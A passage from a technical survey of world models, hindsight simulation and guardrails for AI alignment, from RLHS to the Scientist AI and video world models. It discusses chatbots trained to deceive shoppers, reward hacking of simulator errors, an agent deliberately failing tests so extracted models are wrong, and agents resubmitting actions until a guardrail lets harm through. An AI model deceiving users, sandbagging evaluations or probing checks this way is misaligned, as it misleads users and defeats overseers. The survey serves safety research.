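The central claim of *RLHS* is that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to deceive, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose the simulator wrongly gives the cheap television 8K resolution in 30% of its runs, regardless of the conversation. The false claim then has an average value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for honesty. Lying would score higher than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time, and the chatbot couldn't raise its error rate by being more persuasive.

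An experiment with a weaker simulator gives the claim some support. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model in place of the model ten times its size, true utility after PPO training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate approval. But the simulation task was easy, since a table of product features lists whether a television has 8K.

The independence fails if the simulator's prompt includes the conversation. If the conversation falsely describes a television as having 8K, a language model may well generate a future in which it does. If the false claim raises the error rate from 30% to 80%, its simulated value becomes 0.6 and training favours lying again. As a safeguard, the paper suggests leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulated shopper still has to read it, so developers need to predict what the shopper will do separately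 from what the product will turn out to be.

In RLHS, the evaluator considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so a flattering chatbot might get a higher rating than a neutral one even when both lead to the same purchase.

Simulator errors can distort training even when they don't depend on the conversation. Suppose the simulator wrongly credits one brand with 8K in 80% of runs, whatever the chatbot says. The chatbot's advice still affects which television the shopper buys, so training would reward it for steering shoppers towards that brand. This is model exploitation, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game. The independence argument rules out rewards for corrupting the simulator, but not for exploiting errors it already has.

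The paper's main theorem does not fill this gap, because it concerns how far ahead the evaluator can see. If rewards range from $\underline{r}$ to $\bar{r}$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound falls from about 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50. A longer simulation therefore brings the evaluator's judgement closer to the ideal, but only if the simulated events are right.

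The size of the rare errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses rewards that consist of true utility plus an error. If the error is statistically independent of true utility and very large errors are extremely rare, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are less rare than in the first case, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. It can do this by occasionally producing a vastly overrated response, which barely changes its overall behaviour and so incurs almost no KL penalty.

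An occasional wildly optimistic forecast from a simulator could therefore do more harm than frequent small errors. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models were consistent with the safer, light-tailed case, but thought that error and utility are probably not independent in practice.

Agents that can obtain real outcomes can avoid simulator error. *RELACE* (2026) uses real outcomes to decide which actions in a long task deserve credit. After each attempt, a frozen copy of the agent's model scores every action twice, first in its original context and then with the final observation added. The change in score helps assign the credit. Like RLHS, the method uses hindsight, but it shows no simulated consequences to an evaluator, so its results would not test the claims about simulation.

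### Harms that hindsight does not reveal

An evaluator can correct only the errors that the outcome reveals. *RLHS* reports a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot, which had been trained with partial hindsight, mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it, overpaying by $180 and scoring 770/950 = 0.81. Partial hindsight would have shown only that the racks were adjustable, as promised, so an evaluator would have found nothing wrong. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but outside a simulated shop it is often hard to know what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

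Real users can also remain unaware of a harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users approved more often than average of conversations in which the chatbot risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. They approved much less often than average when there were signs that they had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. This fits the idea that people judge differently once they know the consequences, but the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

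By contrast, approval was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Someone who ended a friendship over a conspiracy theory and still believes it may be grateful for the advice, so asking them to rate it again later wouldn't help. Showing them a simulated outcome might, but only if it revealed something they hadn't discovered themselves.

Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence that training on preferences does not always go as badly as it did in the simulated shop. They tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers on 360 artificial prompts chosen to provoke disempowering responses. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering responses by much.

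### Projecting effects on society

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to predict how the effects of a chatbot's advice might spread through a whole society, whereas a shopping simulation follows one purchase by one person. Given a user's request and the chatbot's draft answer, a language model lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, and so on. For example, advice about economic policy might first change employment and then shift public opinion.

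The result is roughly a tree, except that several events can lead to the same later one. The language model labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. The program selects the most likely and most serious events and identifies the groups they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. For each group, the language model describes likely concerns. The chatbot uses this feedback to rewrite its answer, and developers can train it to prefer the rewritten answers so that it no longer needs the simulation.

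Sun and colleagues compared the rewritten answers with those from three other methods: step-by-step reasoning, picking the best of several answers, and a debate between copies of a model. They took 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks and used GPT-4o to judge which answer was better. The ranges below are their method's win rates against the three alternatives.

| Benchmark | Vicuna answers, GPT-4o-mini projects events | GPT-4o-mini does both |
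|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92–95% | 99% |
| SafeRLHF | 76–83% | 61–71% |
| WildGuardMix | 52–61% | 50–55% |

The second column is the fairer test, because in the first a commercial model helped a 13-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna that had its safety training removed. When GPT-4o-mini did both jobs, the method's advantage shrank on two of the three benchmarks, and on WildGuardMix it lost about 40% of the comparisons. Many of the benchmark prompts are also openly harmful requests, which a chatbot can refuse without forecasting social change.

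The team built a test set of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, on subjects such as education, work and relationships, and human annotators checked them. The method improved detection of indirect harm by more than 20%. But the annotators started from possible consequences drafted by a language model, so the labels partly reflect language models' predictions.

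None of these tests checked whether the projected events would occur. GPT-4o judged the answers, which can improve even if the projections are wrong, because a list of imaginary disasters makes a chatbot more cautious. Of the mistakes the team noticed in the projections, 72% involved implausible causes, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the projected events were wrong.

The only comparison with history was a case based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A user asked for software that would recognise an emissions test and adjust the engine, and the model predicted an investigation and a public outcry. The researchers had removed the names and dates, but the scandal was so widely reported that the model could easily have learned the pattern from it.

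The method also lacks the independence that RLHS relies on, because the model that projects events must take the chatbot's answer as input to predict its effects. An answer that confidently promises new jobs could therefore lead the model to predict new jobs. Grounding is a separate problem, since simulated groups may not react as real ones would.

### The accuracy needed for a guarantee

If developers cannot keep a simulator's errors independent of what it reads, they can try to make the errors small. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, worked out how small they would have to be for a mathematical guarantee. They imagine an AI agent that makes public decisions, such as setting tax rates. For each possible action, a world model generates future states of society, and a sample of citizens, called assessors, rate those states. The estimated reward for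 taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat{r}(s, a) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} W\left(u(s^k)\right),$$

where $s^1, \dots, s^K$ are the simulated futures, $u(s^k)$ is the list of the assessors' ratings of one future, and $W$ combines the ratings into a measure of social welfare. The agent searches several steps ahead and picks the action with the highest estimated total, giving less weight to later welfare. Its policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it achieves expected welfare within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible policy.

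Increasing the number of simulated futures, $K$, reduces the effect of chance, but halving the error takes about four times as many futures. The number of assessors determines how well their ratings represent the whole population. If social welfare is the average rating, the theorem requires $N / (1 + N/2K)$ assessors for a population of $N$. With 1,000 simulated futures, that is about 2,000 assessors for a population of either one million or one billion.

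Sampling works much less well if social welfare means the welfare of the worst-off person. A sample of 2,000 from one million people would leave that person out 99.8% of the time.

More futures and more assessors do nothing to correct the world model. If it wrongly predicts that a tax cut will create jobs, the agent just gets a more precise rating of a future that won't happen. The guarantee therefore requires the KL divergence between the real probabilities and the model's to stay below

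$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^6}{8\, \Delta U^2}$$

for every state and action, where $\Delta U$ is the range of the ratings. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that total welfare ranges from 0 to 10, and the agent may fall short of the best policy by 1. The divergence then has to be below 0.000000125. For an event that really has a 50% chance of happening, the model's estimate would have to be within about 0.025 percentage points. The agent would also have to look at least 64 steps ahead and draw more than 640,000 futures for each action it considered.

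These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and a better algorithm might need fewer samples. Berdoz and Wattenhofer still think it unlikely that anyone could build an accurate enough model of society in most realistic settings. Developers also couldn't measure the model's error exactly without knowing the true probabilities. The proof also assumes that people's preferences stay the same and that each assessor can observe and evaluate an entire state of society.

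They therefore propose a weaker guarantee, which prevents disasters without promising the best result. A filter blocks any action unless the model predicts, with a margin for error, that society could still reach a chosen minimum level of welfare afterwards. The filter can supervise an agent of any design, and in theory it works with a world model of any accuracy, as long as developers know how large the model's error could be. But the margin grows with that possible error, so a less accurate model allows fewer actions, and if the error could be large enough, the filter blocks every action.

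## What a world model adds to a reward function, and where evaluation then sits

A reward model predicts a single number, which is how favourably a person would judge an action. A model of a whole society is about the widest predictor a developer could want, and most designs lie somewhere in between. A model that predicts more can serve more goals without retraining, but it usually costs more to build and run. Prediction alone can't determine which outcomes are good, so a design that replaces the single score with a world model must still include a way to judge them.

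### From one number to a whole scene

| What the model predicts | New goals it can serve without retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for an action | Almost none | New judgements for every new goal |
| Rewards and values along a sequence of actions | Goals that weigh the same outcomes differently, if training covered enough weightings | Several model steps for each decision |
| A compressed state | Goals that depend only on what the compression kept | A new reward function that can read the compressed state |
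| A full observation or a written description | Any goal that an evaluator can judge from the picture or text | The most computation, much of it spent on irrelevant detail |

A reward model that scores rooms for tidiness is in the first row because it does not help when the owner asks for a glass of water.

MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and Atari video games, belongs in the second row. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes how it works. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests promising moves. The program looks several moves ahead by applying the second network repeatedly, and a tree search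 chooses which sequences to explore. Training compares the predictions with the rewards the program received, later estimates of value and the moves the search ranked highest. This training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board, yet MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why so little can be enough. A planner uses a model to compute one-step updates of the form

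$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right],$$

where the policy $\pi$ chooses the action, the model supplies the reward and the next state, and $v$ gives each state a value. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they produce the same update for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the two models apart.

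Suppose the robot waiter's hurried trip can end with the tray on time (worth 10), dropped (worth −20) or late (worth 4). The true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which give an average value of 4. A model that always predicts a late tray is wrong about every trip, but it also gives 4, so a planner does equally well with it. If the robot carries plastic glasses instead, a drop is worth −5 and the true average rises to 7, but the wrong model still gives 4. If training requires the correct average for both kinds of glass, only the true probabilities meet that requirement.

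Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, the value-equivalent models become fewer, until only the true one is left. In a world with ten states, two actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. If a model has to be right for two policies that always choose different actions, at most 100 of those numbers remain free with five independent value functions, and none remain free with ten.

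A value-equivalent model also works for mixtures of the value functions that shaped it. The model trained on both kinds of glass would correctly give 5.5 for glasses with a penalty of 12.5 for dropping them. It might be useless if the diner started to care about noise, because no value function in training depended on noise. This narrowness allows the model to be small. Grimm and colleagues show that when a network is too limited to represent the world exactly, the weights that best predict the observed transitions may give wrong values, even though other weights in the same network would give the right ones.

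Ha and Schmidhuber's racing program belongs in the third row, because its network predicted the next compressed frame whether or not the details mattered for driving. Kim (2026) classifies world models by what they discard in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, and argues that keeping more information does not make a model better. A model can predict most of a camera image accurately and still lose the detail that a decision depends on. A pill on a bedroom carpet fills only a few pixels, so a compression trained to reproduce images may drop it, and no reward function added later could get the robot to pick it up. In theory, an exact belief state, combined with correct models of the world, is enough to plan for any goal defined on the hidden state, but learned compressions only approximate that belief state.

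A model that predicts full images can keep the pill, and a person can judge the predicted scene. Written descriptions are more compact and suit evaluators that are language models, but whatever writes the description selects what to leave out before the evaluator sees it. Using written predictions can also take much more computation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested language-model agents with and without written predictions of each action's consequences. When the predictions could block an action, the agents used about three times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on household tasks and about six times as many on office-style digital tasks.

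### World models hidden in trained agents

Developers might not need a separate world model if a capable agent already contains one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *General agents need world models*) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must contain one.

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a chain of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then picking up a tray, and the goal's *depth* is the length of that chain. A goal can also offer alternative chains, and completing any of them counts as success. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The agent must see the whole state and behave deterministically. The environment must have a finite number of states,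 at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other.

A researcher can extract a probability from such an agent by giving it a choice between two bets. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often a robot drops its tray when it hurries, and someone sets up a new tray after every trip. The robot's goal is *either* to press a red button and then drop the tray at most $k$ times in 20 hurried trips, *or* to press a blue button and then drop it more than $k$ times. If the true probability is 0.2, about four drops are typical. At $k = 3$ the blue bet succeeds 59% of the time, so a good agent presses blue. At $k = 4$ the red bet succeeds 63% of the time, so it presses red. The switch between these values shows that the robot drops about one tray in five, and the researcher only has to see which button it presses first at each $k$.

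Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate $\hat{P}$ obtained from the agent's choices differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the 20% chance of a drop and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 8.4 percentage points at depth 51 and 4.2 at depth 201, so halving the bound takes roughly four times the depth. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, must still be accurate to within 2.5 points if it can handle goals of depth 5,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not encode any transition probabilities.

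They also tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. In the earlier example, silently moving the walking frame caused a fall 2.4% of the time. At depth 51 and $\delta = 0.1$, the permitted error for that probability is 3.2 percentage points, so an agent could satisfy the theorem while treating a fall as impossible. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, so it does not cover worlds with permanent harm, such as those in which people die.

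Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that picks its button by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate on these bets, and its choices reveal nothing. The agent may also see only part of the state, but the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the hidden world. People's beliefs are hidden from a household robot, so if developers judge the robot only by its sensor readings, it might never need an accurate model of those beliefs. The extended theorem could also fail if agents had to reach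 their goals quickly. A separate result reduces the number of goals needed for deterministic agents, by showing that bets between just two chains of events are enough to recover the probabilities.

Both theorems show that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent has an explicit model, that it plans with one, or that anyone could find one by looking inside the network. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits. They hope developers will be able to extract models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans, which would be valuable because the extracted model would improve as the agent became more capable. But the procedure needs a list of all the states, and even the experiment's small environment has up to 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. The procedure also assumes that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal it receives.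 An agent that deliberately failed some tests would violate the theorem's conditions, and the extracted model could then be wrong in the places a developer wanted to check.

### Turning a predicted state into a reward

An extracted model would contain transition probabilities but no rewards, so the goal would have to come from elsewhere. One option is to describe the goal as a state and reward the agent for getting closer to it. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) does this with StateFactory, a method that needs no training on examples of reward.

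A language model reads each observation and lists the objects with their attributes, for example a mug that is hot and on the table. It turns the goal into a similar list, which it updates during the task. For each object in the goal, a program finds the best match in the current state. It multiplies the similarity of the objects' names by the average similarity of their attributes, then averages the results over the goal's objects. If the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet, and the program scores "on the table" as 0.4 similar to "in the cabinet", the hot mug on the table gives a reward of $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$. Putting it in the cabinet raises the reward to 1.

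Shen and colleagues tested the rewards on 2,454 recorded attempts at tasks in five text environments, including household chores, online shopping and stacking blocks. For the expert part of a successful attempt, the correct reward rises evenly from 0 to 1, while failed attempts by a random agent earn 0. They measured error with a version of EPIC distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and correct rewards. The error is 0 for perfect agreement and 0.71 for no correlation.

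| Source of the reward | Average error over the five environments |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on all five | 0.282 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Language model asked to score progress directly | 0.322 |
| Reward models trained on only one of the five | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| VLWM-critic, a scoring model trained on other data | 0.738 |

The reward models trained on one environment did well there, but their error was on average 138% higher in the others. This supports the case for predicting states, because the features that made a score accurate in one environment did not carry over. Error also depended on how the state was structured. Comparing raw observations with the goal gave an error of 0.57. Summarising the state in text reduced it to 0.43, separating the objects to 0.35 and separating their attributes to 0.30. The advantage over asking a language model directly is modest, and the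 direct method was better in two of the five environments.

An agent's success rate also rose when it used StateFactory's rewards to rank its candidate actions, from 34% to 56% on household tasks, from 85% to 93% on block stacking and from 23% to 35% on simple science experiments. The baseline agent did not rank candidates, so some of the gain may come from considering several actions before choosing one.

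StateFactory measures progress towards a stated goal, which is a much narrower task than judging whether an outcome is good. Its reward is an average over only the objects that the goal mentions. A robot that breaks a plate on its way to the cabinet earns the same reward as one that doesn't, even if the predicted state lists the broken plate correctly.

### Three places for the evaluation

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes building a broader evaluator into the agent. The agent has a world model, an actor that proposes actions and a *cost module* that scores the predicted states, with lower scores being better. Designers set one part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change. The other part, a critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts later reward. The actor looks for the sequence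 of actions with the lowest total cost. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could encourage empathy by favouring states in which the agent perceives joy in the people nearby.

If a fall has a cost of 100 and waking someone has a cost of 0.5, such an agent would move the walking frame and tell its owner. The cost module ranks every option, so the agent can always reach a decision. But the actor searches for whatever scores best, so it may exploit errors in the world model. Fixing the intrinsic cost prevents it from drifting but doesn't make it correct. For example, a fixed joy detector that responds to forced smiles would keep rewarding them.

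By 2026 researchers had developed the predictor much further than the evaluator. Kim lists models from 2023 to 2026, including V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, that follow LeCun's idea of predicting compressed representations instead of pixels, and warns that accurate prediction does not show that such a model is ready for planning. Shen and colleagues report that related systems that do plan often use the distance between a predicted representation and the goal as the cost. That is enough to guide a robot arm in placing a cup, but it has the same limitation as StateFactory and is far from an intrinsic cost that covers empathy.

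*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) puts the evaluation outside the agent, in a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable. A verifier then has to show that, according to a world model, the agent's behaviour meets the specification. It must give either a proof or a bound on the probability, in a form that others can check.

Suppose the specification for the household robot limits the chance of a fall to 0.5% a night. Only the silent move should fail, but if the world model leaves out the owner's beliefs, the verifier can correctly prove from that model that the silent move passes too. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model is accurate, and the specification can only cover things the model represents.

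This dependence is still the main obstacle. Berdoz and Wattenhofer calculate how accurate a model of society would have to be for one such guarantee. Richens and colleagues note that agents may also become capable faster than people can learn to model the world those agents act in, and they propose extracting models from the agents themselves. Cifuentes's extension of that theorem, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, advances the mathematics but does not show how to obtain a model of people that a verifier could rely on.

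Yoshua Bengio's group proposed a third arrangement in 2025, the *Scientist AI*, in which a predictor estimates the probability of harm and a guardrail blocks actions that are too risky. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate "someone claimed that X" from "X", so it can learn from what people write without treating their claims as facts or imitating their aims. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. A predictor trained this way should have no incentive to frighten or reassure its users to bring about a particular result.

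The guardrail compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds if the system does nothing. Leaving the walking frame alone gives a 0.3% chance of a fall, and moving it silently multiplies the odds by about 8. In the logarithmic units that Bengio and colleagues use, the difference is 2.1, so a threshold of 1 would block the silent move. Moving the frame and telling the owner halves the odds and would pass. People still make the value judgement, because they decide which harms the predictor estimates and where to set the threshold.

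The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would let serious harm past the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with the same error on the training objective, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, because a harmful plan would require many coordinated false answers and consequence-invariant training does not directly favour such answers, but they have not yet measured either factor in a working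 system.

The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build on top of it. If the training data contain little about people reaching for furniture that has moved, even an honest predictor could underestimate the risk of moving the frame. Bengio and colleagues say their results do not settle whether the data are good enough for the predictor to recognise the relevant hazards.

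The Scientist AI was still in development in late 2026. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. In July LawZero received computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a largely promotional article from November.

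The specification and the guardrail both reject unacceptable actions but don't choose among the rest. The household robot may either leave the frame or move it with a warning, and it needs another objective, perhaps an ordinary reward model, to decide. The specification and the guardrail are easier to define than a complete cost module because people only have to agree on what is unacceptable.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on how well such a filter works with ordinary language models, though they did not test the Scientist AI itself. They compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on predictions. In the main experiment, each of four models predicted the consequences of its own actions. On the digital tasks, the compulsory check raised all four models' scores for following safety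 rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but lowered two models' task-completion scores by 5 to 8 points. On the household tasks, the check increased the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one model, from 20% to 33%, and the other three did slightly or clearly worse. Advice alone had small, inconsistent effects.

An agent whose action fails the check can revise it and try again, which brings back some of the pressure that LeCun's actor puts on its cost module. If a guardrail wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions, its errors are independent, and an agent proposes ten different harmful actions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Zhao and colleagues also found that some safety gains survived when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. An improvement in an agent's safety record is therefore weak evidence that its world model forecasts harm correctly, because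 having to reconsider an action may help even when the forecast is wrong.

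## Predicting physical consequences

An evaluator or guardrail can judge only the outcomes that a world model predicts. For a robot, the first outcomes are physical, such as whether the glasses stay on the tray. Researchers mostly teach models to predict these from video, in one of three ways. The model can predict a compressed state, predict the features that a separately trained network extracts from an image, or predict the video itself. Ordinary footage can teach any of these models how objects usually move, but only recordings that include a robot's commands can teach what those commands do. Such recordings are scarce, so it matters how many each method needs.

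### Compressed states

The Dreamer family of agents develops the approach of Ha and Schmidhuber's racing program. Oh writes the recurrent form of such a model as

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad \hat{z}_t \sim p(z \mid h_t), \quad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, x_t), \quad \hat{x}_t \sim p(x \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The memory $h_t$ summarises the past, including the last action. The model predicts a compressed state $\hat{z}_t$ from memory alone. It then computes a second state $z_t$ from both the memory and the new image $x_t$, and uses $z_t$ to reconstruct the image. Training brings $\hat{z}_t$ closer to $z_t$ and the reconstruction closer to the real image. Once the predicted states are good enough, the model can run without images, and an agent can practise on its predictions. The model samples each state from a distribution, so a tray carried in a hurry can fall in some rollouts and arrive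 safely in others.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Finding a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent collected one within 100 million steps of play. The world model's training objective shaped the agents' internal states more than the rewards did.

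A robot can't practise for 100 million steps on real glasses. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore built Dreamer 4 to learn entirely from recordings. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. During training, a program mixes each compressed frame $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$, and the network $f$ has to recover the clean frame:

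$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \tau)\, z_0 + \tau z_1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \left\| f(\tilde{z}, \tau, d, a) - z_1 \right\|^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the real frame that remains, $a$ is the sequence of actions and $d$ is the size of each denoising step. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A second part of the loss trains the network so that one large step gives the same result as two steps of half the size. As a result, Dreamer 4 needs only 4 steps per frame, where typical models of this kind need 64 or more. It can generate 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, but its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

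Dreamer 4 first learned to predict Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate successful play and to predict rewards, and finally improved its policy in games simulated by its world model. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on ordinary play as well as successes, because a model trained mostly on successes generates futures that are too optimistic.

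In 1,000 games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. The best imitation-only agent built on an existing vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, but it was the first agent to find them after learning from recordings alone.

The most useful result for robotics is that a small fraction of the action data produced most of the improvement in prediction. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on all the video but withheld most of the actions. They scored how closely predicted frames matched real ones, with 0% set by a model trained without actions and 100% by a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%.

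In another test, Hafner and colleagues trained the model with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but it still reached 76% and 80% in two other regions where its training data had only video. However, a mouse and keyboard work the same way throughout Minecraft, whereas robots differ in their joints, grippers and motors. They also trained the model on robot video, and people could steer an arm in the model's simulation to flip a bowl or move a towel. They presented these as examples and did not measure success rates on a real robot.

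### Learned features

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as a design for world models. An encoder network turns each frame into features, and a second network predicts the next frame's features from the current ones and an action. Predicting features instead of pixels saves a lot of computation. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes for a comparable method that generates pixels.

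Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trains an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action data. V-JEPA 2-AC adds a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, a public dataset in which people operate Franka robot arms by remote control. Given only a picture of the desired result, the system picked up and placed objects in two laboratories where it had not trained.

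Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, enlarged the predictor to 8 billion parameters and trained it on 6,692 hours of robot activity, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. Several cameras filmed some of this activity, which brings the total to 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. The encoder stays fixed, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t \left\| \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \right\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t \left\| \tilde{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \right\|_1,$$

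where $z_{t+1}$ holds the real features of the next frame. The model predicts $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ from real earlier frames and $\tilde{z}_{t+1}$ from its own earlier predictions. The second term prepares it for long rollouts, in which it has no real frames to correct it.

RoboJEPA predicts a single future, which seriously limits its use for judging risk. The $\|\cdot\|_1$ in its loss adds up absolute errors, and the single prediction that minimises expected absolute error is the median. If a tray carried in a hurry arrives safely 80% of the time and falls 20% of the time, the median of every feature is its value for a safe arrival, so a perfectly trained model would never predict a fall. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a probabilistic version of JEPA that could represent both outcomes, but its developers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

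Larger models predicted better. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it accurately forecast the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training computation grew. The robot arm learned to reach a position at around $10^{20}$ operations, to reach it while holding an object at around $3 \times 10^{20}$, and to avoid obstacles at around $10^{21}$. Pushing objects in the right direction came last, at around $10^{22}$, and even the simplest prediction about moving a walking frame belongs to this stage.

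The same curve suggests that the models are close to the lowest error they can reach with the original data and training method. Training on longer rollouts and sharper images lowered that limit. It also made success on the obstacle task, where smaller models had often beaten larger ones, rise with computation again.

### Generated video

The third kind of model generates the video itself. It usually does this by removing noise, as Dreamer 4 does, but with enough detail for a person to watch. Google DeepMind's Genie models create scenes that a user can explore. The first Genie, in 2024, was trained on video that had no recorded actions. It learned its controls by inferring a small set of codes for the changes between frames. A robot would still need some recorded actions to connect such codes to its motors.

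Hafner and colleagues point out that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and a single general "interact" button, so it can't be used to compare two ways of gripping a glass. In *Genie 4* (2026), Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced a successor on 27 October with sound, more natural human motion and what they call advanced physics. Only selected testers have access (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), which limits independent checks of its physics.

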